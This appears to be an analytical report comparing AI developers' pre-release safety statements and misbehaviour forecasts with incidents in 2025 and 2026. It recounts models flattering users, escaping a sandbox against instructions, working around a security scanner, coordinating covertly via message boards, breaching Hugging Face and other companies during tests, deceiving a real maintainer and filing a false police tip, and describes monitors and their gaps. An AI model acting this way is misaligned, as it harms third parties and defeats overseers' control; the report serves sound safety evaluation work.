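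The estimates were rough but informative. Their correlation with real rates was 0.65, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the main study, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

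Seeing a model's full reasoning helps a grader spot deception, but outsiders usually can't see it. Hiding it raised the average error on misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The bigger weakness was in six categories involving tool use and longer tasks, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, so they hardly resemble the work people now give to agents.

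Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four developers on WildChat, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of these models also appear in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, and the two rankings put them in almost the same order. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the judge may favour models that follow OpenAI's policies. A second judge gave nearly the same order, but it was another OpenAI model. They had no real-use rates for the other companies' models, so the agreement with Petri doesn't show that either ranking matches what customers experience.

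Outsiders usually can't run a model until its release, so a WildChat estimate would normally come too late to be a pre-release forecast. It could still help test safety statements. A researcher could run every new model on WildChat on launch day and add the result to the public forecast, and a developer's statement would then have to improve on an estimate that anyone could have made.

### Forecasts in later system cards

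OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published when the model came out, includes some simulated rates in a section on "representative prompts", the company's earlier name for this kind of estimate. The study's main results use later forecasts from the revised simulation.

The GPT-5.5 card, published on 23 April, estimated that 56 in every 100,000 of the model's replies would violate OpenAI's harassment policy. It described the method as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures aren't comparable, because OpenAI changed its simulation considerably between the cards, so they don't show that harassment fell by 85%. The July card also predicts about as much forbidden content overall as with GPT-5.5.

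OpenAI also said that it couldn't fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened, because its methods had changed. The forecasts would otherwise have suited a test of safety statements, since they were published and gave numbers. The company promised to make such checks a priority in future cards. It could also keep a copy of each old grader and run it on real conversations after release.

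The July card reports that its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures come from simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, so they measure how realistic the simulation is, not how well it predicts a new model's behaviour.

OpenAI has also extended the method to coding agents, using employees' own tasks. A second AI model simulates responses from files, websites and other tools, so that the unreleased model can't damage anything real. In the main study, a judge shown a real and a simulated transcript mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI says it saw increases of a similar size when it monitored employees' actual use. Futurum Group's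 *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the Astra card includes a simulation of more than 54,000 such tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions in its July card that results from employees' tasks don't directly measure safety for customers.

### From misbehaviour to incidents

The study avoids the two worst problems in counting incidents. The researchers sampled conversations directly, so they counted misbehaviour whether or not anyone complained. They also measured it as a rate per 100,000 replies, which doesn't depend on how popular the model is.

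OpenAI made the forecasts, chose the categories, built the grader and supplied the outcomes, so the check was not independent. Using the same grader before and after release makes the rates comparable, but it also hides errors common to both measurements. If the grader misses a subtle kind of manipulation both in simulation and in real use, the forecast will still look accurate.

The main study also left out business customers, software that uses the models through OpenAI's programming interface, the Codex coding agent, and any conversation with an attached file. Those are some of the settings where a model can do the most damage. The simulations are also unlikely to catch very rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

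GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in about one reply in 310, and hardly any of those replies will make the news. A single conversation with a vulnerable person might make the news, even if the average rate of misbehaviour is low. Emotional reliance, in which a model encourages a user to depend on it, is one of the categories closest to that danger. The simulation predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, slightly fewer than with GPT-5.2, but the real rate was 32.1.

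## Frontier release statements and the incidents of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's forecasts covered faults common enough to count in ordinary chats. The incidents people argued about in 2025 and 2026 were rarer and mostly worse. Chatbots flattered or insulted the public, and AI agents broke into the computers of companies unconnected to their task. No developer is known to have published a numerical forecast of these events, so the only way to judge the release statements is to compare each one with what happened next.

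### Twelve releases and what followed

The twelve releases below come from three developers. Some are included because of a famous incident, and the others because they came out without one. "None known" means that neither the developer's main disclosures nor the Associated Press timeline of 24 October 2026 links the released model to an incident, though one may still have occurred.

| Release | Statement at release | Harm it concerned | Incident reported | Did the statement address it? |
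|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 25 April 2025 | No system card for the update | None | Flattered users and encouraged rash decisions | No |
| Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | No system card at launch | None | Repeated a Hitler joke as its own name; looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own | No |
| Grok Imagine, August 2025 | No system card | None | Sexualised images of real people, some of them children | No |
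| Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | Alignment risk "very low" | Misalignment | Broke into a real company during a test | Only in general terms |
| Claude Mythos 5, 9 June 2026 | Anthropic rated alignment risk "very low" but warned of "reckless or destructive actions" | Misalignment | Spread malicious software in one test and tried to deceive a real person in another | Yes, in the warning |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 30 June 2026 | Anthropic saw "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models" | Misalignment | None known | No incident to match |
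| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July 2026 | OpenAI found it "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" | Hacking | Took part in the attack on Hugging Face during a test | Yes, with a reassurance about hacking and a separate warning about overstepping |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | Anthropic saw "no new concerning alignment properties" | Misalignment | None known | No incident to match |
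| GPT-5.6 Sol update, August 2026 | "High" capability | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons | None known | No incident to match |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Anthropic rated the risk "low rather than very low" | Catastrophe from misalignment | None known | No incident to match |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | "Critical" capability | Hacking | None known | No incident to match |
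| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | Risk "low" | Catastrophe from misalignment | None known | No incident to match |

Even a short rating can be hard to record. On release day, the Mythos 5 card gave the alignment risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in a later section. Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. A coder who had saved the release-day copy, as coders should, would have had to choose between the two ratings. The difference matters because Anthropic raised its rating by the same step in September, from "very low" to "low".

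The "very low" rating for Opus 4.7 is second-hand, taken from a summary of Zvi's review on the site 4o4-ai. All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* dates the 232-page card and the model's general release to 16 April. Anyone coding this release for a real test should take the rating from the card.

GPT-5.6 Sol has more than one release date. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a preview on 26 June with the company's "most robust safety stack to date". At the US government's request, OpenAI restricted the preview to a small group of trusted partners. It published the fuller card on 9 July. In August OpenAI released an updated model under the same name for ordinary chats, while people using the coding agent Codex stayed on the July version. An incident report from September that names only "GPT-5.6 Sol" could therefore refer to either the July or the August version.

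### Two failures in public use

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

In a post on 2 May 2025, OpenAI explained that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway. None of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured flattery. A safety statement could have told outsiders about the testers' doubts, but OpenAI published no system card for the update.

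A researcher could also treat the update as part of the original GPT-4o release of 13 May 2024. That release's card, published in August 2024, discussed users' emotional reliance on the model. The flattery began 18 days before the end of a 12-month follow-up period, so this definition of a release would change the row from "no card, incident" to "card, incident".

On 8 July 2025, the account of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI launched Grok 4 the next day, so the incident came before the release that people tend to associate with it. xAI blamed a change to the code and instructions around the bot and said the underlying language model was not responsible.

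Within a week of Grok 4's release, xAI admitted that the model, when asked for its surname, had searched the web and repeated a joke about Hitler that the earlier incident had made popular. When asked for its opinion, it had searched for what Musk or xAI thought. The company did not publish a model card for Grok 4 until August, so a coder who gathered the documents in September 2025 might have mistaken the card for a pre-release statement.

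From late December 2025, users of X used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. X restricted the feature in January 2026 after regulators in several countries intervened. The missing system card would count as a warning under the theory of verifiable disclosure, but the public could see the danger without it because xAI had advertised a "spicy" mode for its image generator.

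### The model whose failures OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. During limited, monitored internal use, the model did things that "our existing deployment evaluations had not captured".

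Earlier models usually gave up and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one case it was competing on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to submit results publicly on GitHub, and spent about an hour finding a way out of the sandbox to do so.

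OpenAI quickly closed the submission but could not take the result back, because other competitors had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Nobody seems to have been hurt.

In another case the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked it, the model worked around the scanner and openly told the user what it was doing. OpenAI points out that each step could look acceptable by itself. A safeguard that approves or blocks one action at a time may therefore miss what a long series of actions is leading to.

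OpenAI suspended access to the model and made four changes:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it.
- It gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out. The company restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

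OpenAI also says that better results on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in real use. That would be good evidence that a well-designed test can predict behaviour, but the account includes no figures. Zvi praised the company for suspending the model and for its candour, but he objects that the changes mostly catch the model's escape attempts and do little to remove its inclination to try. He also suspects that "no serious circumvention" means there were some less serious cases.

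The table omits this model because OpenAI had not released it to the public. The case is still relevant to the value of release statements, because a system card based on the tests OpenAI had at the time would probably have reassured readers about a model that the company then had to withdraw from its own staff.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's account of the long-running model is dated 20 July 2026, the same day its investigators connected a different set of agents to an intrusion at Hugging Face. The account is consistent with that finding because the new safeguards covered the internal use of one model, and OpenAI had deliberately left them off during the hacking tests that led to the attack.

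OpenAI changed its account of which models were responsible over the following weeks. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) first blamed a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it added that the second model was a research prototype never intended for release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, says this prototype drove the main attack. Sol's agents reproduced one of the methods and copied some private test data into a public dataset. A coder working from the July announcement could easily have attributed the whole attack to Sol, although the August account attributes most of it to a prototype that no system card had described.

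During training in May, agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages. Later that month, some of them reached the internet without permission. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how far the communication had gone. They had the affected service rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, and the hacking tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board.

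Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data, and credentials for the company's internal messaging. They had already got into a customer's application at Modal, another cloud company, and they later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected.

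The agents were looking for answers to a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept going because they had read online that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

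OpenAI ran the original tests without the protections it applies to customers' models. It later tested how readily a model would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that adding ChatGPT's standard software and instructions could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. It also found that its existing monitoring of the models' reasoning, which it hadn't used in the original tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A breach in a test is therefore a poor guide to how often the same model would breach systems when customers use it.

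The GPT-5.6 card came out two days before the intrusion. Its claim that Sol could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets may still be correct, because Sol was not the main attacker and repeated a method that other agents had found. But a reader who inferred from it that Sol was unlikely to be involved in a serious breach would have been wrong.

### Test incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

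OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs had reached real organisations. In each run, the company had asked Claude to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network and told it that it had no internet access. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that ran the tests.

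| Model | What happened | What the model did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | In four runs it broke into a company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four that the system was real, and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | It published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose credentials it took | Considered that the internet might be real, then talked itself out of it |
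| Unreleased research model | It searched about 9,000 systems and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models' alignment. It says the models believed they were in an exercise, and that the safeguards on its public products would have blocked the models' actions. It adds that the newest of the three models behaved best, but warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

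The set-up alone does not easily explain Opus 4.7's behaviour, because the model continued even after identifying its target as real. Anthropic says the lengths Mythos 5 went to "fall short of ideal behavior".

A later disclosure further weakens the set-up explanation for Mythos 5. According to the Associated Press, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model in the summer of 2026, and the model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Anthropic told the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people, but still found it "very difficult to shift".

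Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its Muse models had hacked another company during testing by Irregular. Irregular attributed the incident to the same kind of test environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also during Irregular's tests. The Associated Press timeline doesn't give a version number for the Muse or Gemini model, so neither case can be matched to a model card.

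The smallest of these incidents involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in October 2025. In July 2026, Anthropic had the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page, the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never passed it on.

### The incidents that happened after a release

A release statement is about a product that customers can use, so it can be tested only against incidents that happen once they have it. Most of the incidents of 2026 fail that condition:

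| Incident | Setting | Can it test a release statement? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Public use | Yes, though the update had no card |
| Grok 4's replies | Public use | Yes, though it had no card at launch |
| Grok's sexualised images | Public use | Yes, though the product had no card |
| Opus 4.7 and the breached company | Test without product safeguards | No |
| Mythos 5's malicious software and false identities | Tests | No |
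| GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the Hugging Face attack | Test without product safeguards | No |
| OpenAI's research prototype at Hugging Face | Test | No, never released |
| Anthropic's research model | Test | No, not a released model |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Internal use and testing | No, not released |
| Gemini and Muse | Tests | No, version unknown |
| Haiku 4.5's false tip | Anthropic's own task | No |

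This removes the incidents from the Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rows of the first table. Going by dates alone, Sol's incident would have stayed, because OpenAI had released the model before the attack. For the two Claude models, Anthropic says only that the earliest of its incidents date from April, so the incidents for one or both models may have happened before release.

Test incidents are arguably worth keeping when a statement concerns what the model itself can do, as OpenAI's claim about Sol's hacking does. A researcher could compare capability claims with test incidents in a second analysis, provided the results are kept separate from those for customers. This analysis would need to measure exposure by the number of test runs for each model.

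### Missed, warned about or not covered

Some people have concluded from these cases that developers' statements missed the failures, and others that the cards contained warnings about them. Still others have concluded that the failures were in security and test design, which developers never claimed the cards covered.

The evidence that developers missed failures is strongest for GPT-4o and OpenAI's long-running model, because OpenAI said so in both cases. The launch process for the GPT-4o update had no test for flattery, and the tests for the long-running model were too short for a model that could work for days. More broadly, Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that tests with a single prompt can miss behaviour that only appears as a conversation develops, Business Standard reports. OpenAI published no system card for either the update or the long-running model, so its two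 cases show that pre-release tests can miss failures, but not how often published safety statements do.

The Mythos 5 card best supports the view that developers gave warning. It said that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal workings suggested it knew these actions were wrong. This fairly describes what the model did to the software maintainer. OpenAI's card likewise said that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. Zvi, an outside commentator, concluded from OpenAI's preview card in *GPT-5.6* that Sol had an "overeager willingness to blow past user restrictions".

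These warnings were vague, however. Neither mentioned a possible attack on a company outside the test or gave a time frame. Similar warnings appear on nearly every frontier card, including those of models without a known incident, so they can't help anyone choose between models. Mythos 5.1 has no known incident, but its card reports that the model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the responses that Anthropic monitored during internal use, and that it read files outside its sandbox during a partner's test.

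Set-up explains how the agents got out. Three developers had incidents in tests run by a single contractor, and OpenAI had switched off protections that would probably have stopped its agents. System cards say a lot about models and little about the security of the buildings, so to speak, in which companies test them. None of the six points that open the GPT-5.6 card mentions the risk of a model escaping a test, although OpenAI had dealt with a security incident of that kind four days earlier. (It involved other models, and OpenAI says the people in charge didn't yet understand its significance.)

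Poor security doesn't explain why one model took advantage of it and another stopped. At Hugging Face, too, some agents read the message board, decided that the activity was wrong and refused to join in. The breaches most plausibly happened because models acted on opportunities that poor security gave them. The cards covered the models' behaviour in general terms and hardly mentioned security. A section on how a developer contains its models during testing would have been more useful to Hugging Face, which was not a customer, than any rating of the finished product.

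### A rating that followed the incidents

Better alignment ratings from Anthropic seem to predict more incidents. Anthropic rated Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 "very low" risk, and two of the four were involved in test incidents. It gave Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 the higher-risk rating of "low", and neither has a known incident.

Zvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the model's rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Anthropic published the model's card on 24 July, the day its reviewers identified all three breaches. The review had started only the day before, so whoever wrote the card may not have known about them. Anthropic changed the rating in an August risk report, and the Mythos 5.1 card of 1 September attributes the change to greater uncertainty "in light of recent incident disclosures".

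The information behind the new rating was already in the news on 30 July. The company was probably responding honestly to the evidence, and a company that never revised its ratings would deserve less trust.

The models rated "low" have also had little time to accumulate incident reports. By 24 October, Mythos 5.1 had been out for 53 days and Opus 5.5 for 32, compared with 191 for Opus 4.7. The Philadelphia tip took 83 days to become public, and Google's incidents took about four months.

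GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating has a similarly short record, and OpenAI had partly anticipated it on 26 August, eight days before the release, when it wrote that models of Astra's class might have critical hacking abilities. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI found that an unreleased version gave itself instructions to ignore its developer, but this failure had not appeared in the public version by mid-September.

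### Why the table can't give a rate

Six of the twelve releases in the first table have an incident, but this share can't be generalized to all frontier releases, since Grok 4 and GPT-5.6 Sol are in the table because of their incidents. Adding Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which came out on 28 May 2026 and has no known incident, lowers the share from 50% to 46%. Also leaving out the test incidents lowers it to 23%. Adding enough releases from smaller companies with no known incidents could lower it below 5%.

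Comparing releases with and without cards is just as misleading, because the three releases without a card were chosen for their incidents. GPT-4.1 also came out without a system card, but the table leaves it out because it had no well-known incident. With the test incidents excluded, all three releases without a card have an incident and none of the nine with a card does. If incidents fell on three of the twelve releases at random, the chance of this split would be 1 in 220, but because of how the releases were chosen, the split is not strong evidence that a missing card is a bad sign.

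A likelihood ratio can still be valid when cases are chosen by outcome. It was in the study of security breaches, because the researchers picked the unbreached companies at random. These twelve releases are not a random sample. The ones with incidents are the most famous, and the ones without come mostly from Anthropic, which publishes a long, dated card with nearly every model.

The incidents aren't independent either. Cases at three developers came from Irregular's test environments. Anthropic began searching because OpenAI had disclosed an attack, and it found more incidents. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that the two companies' disclosures, nine days apart, "do not establish an industry pattern".

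The models also differed too much in how widely they were used for a simple count of incidents to be a fair comparison. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Simula reports that, after its release, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, and that Anthropic responded by shutting both down for everyone. A model can't cause incidents among customers while it is shut down, whatever its card said.

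Anthropic's review contains one rate. Claude attacked a real company in six of the 141,006 test runs in which it could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. The runs were spread over several models, and Anthropic didn't publish the number for each. Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six, but without those numbers we can't tell whether it was more likely than Mythos 5 to attack a real company or was simply tested more often.
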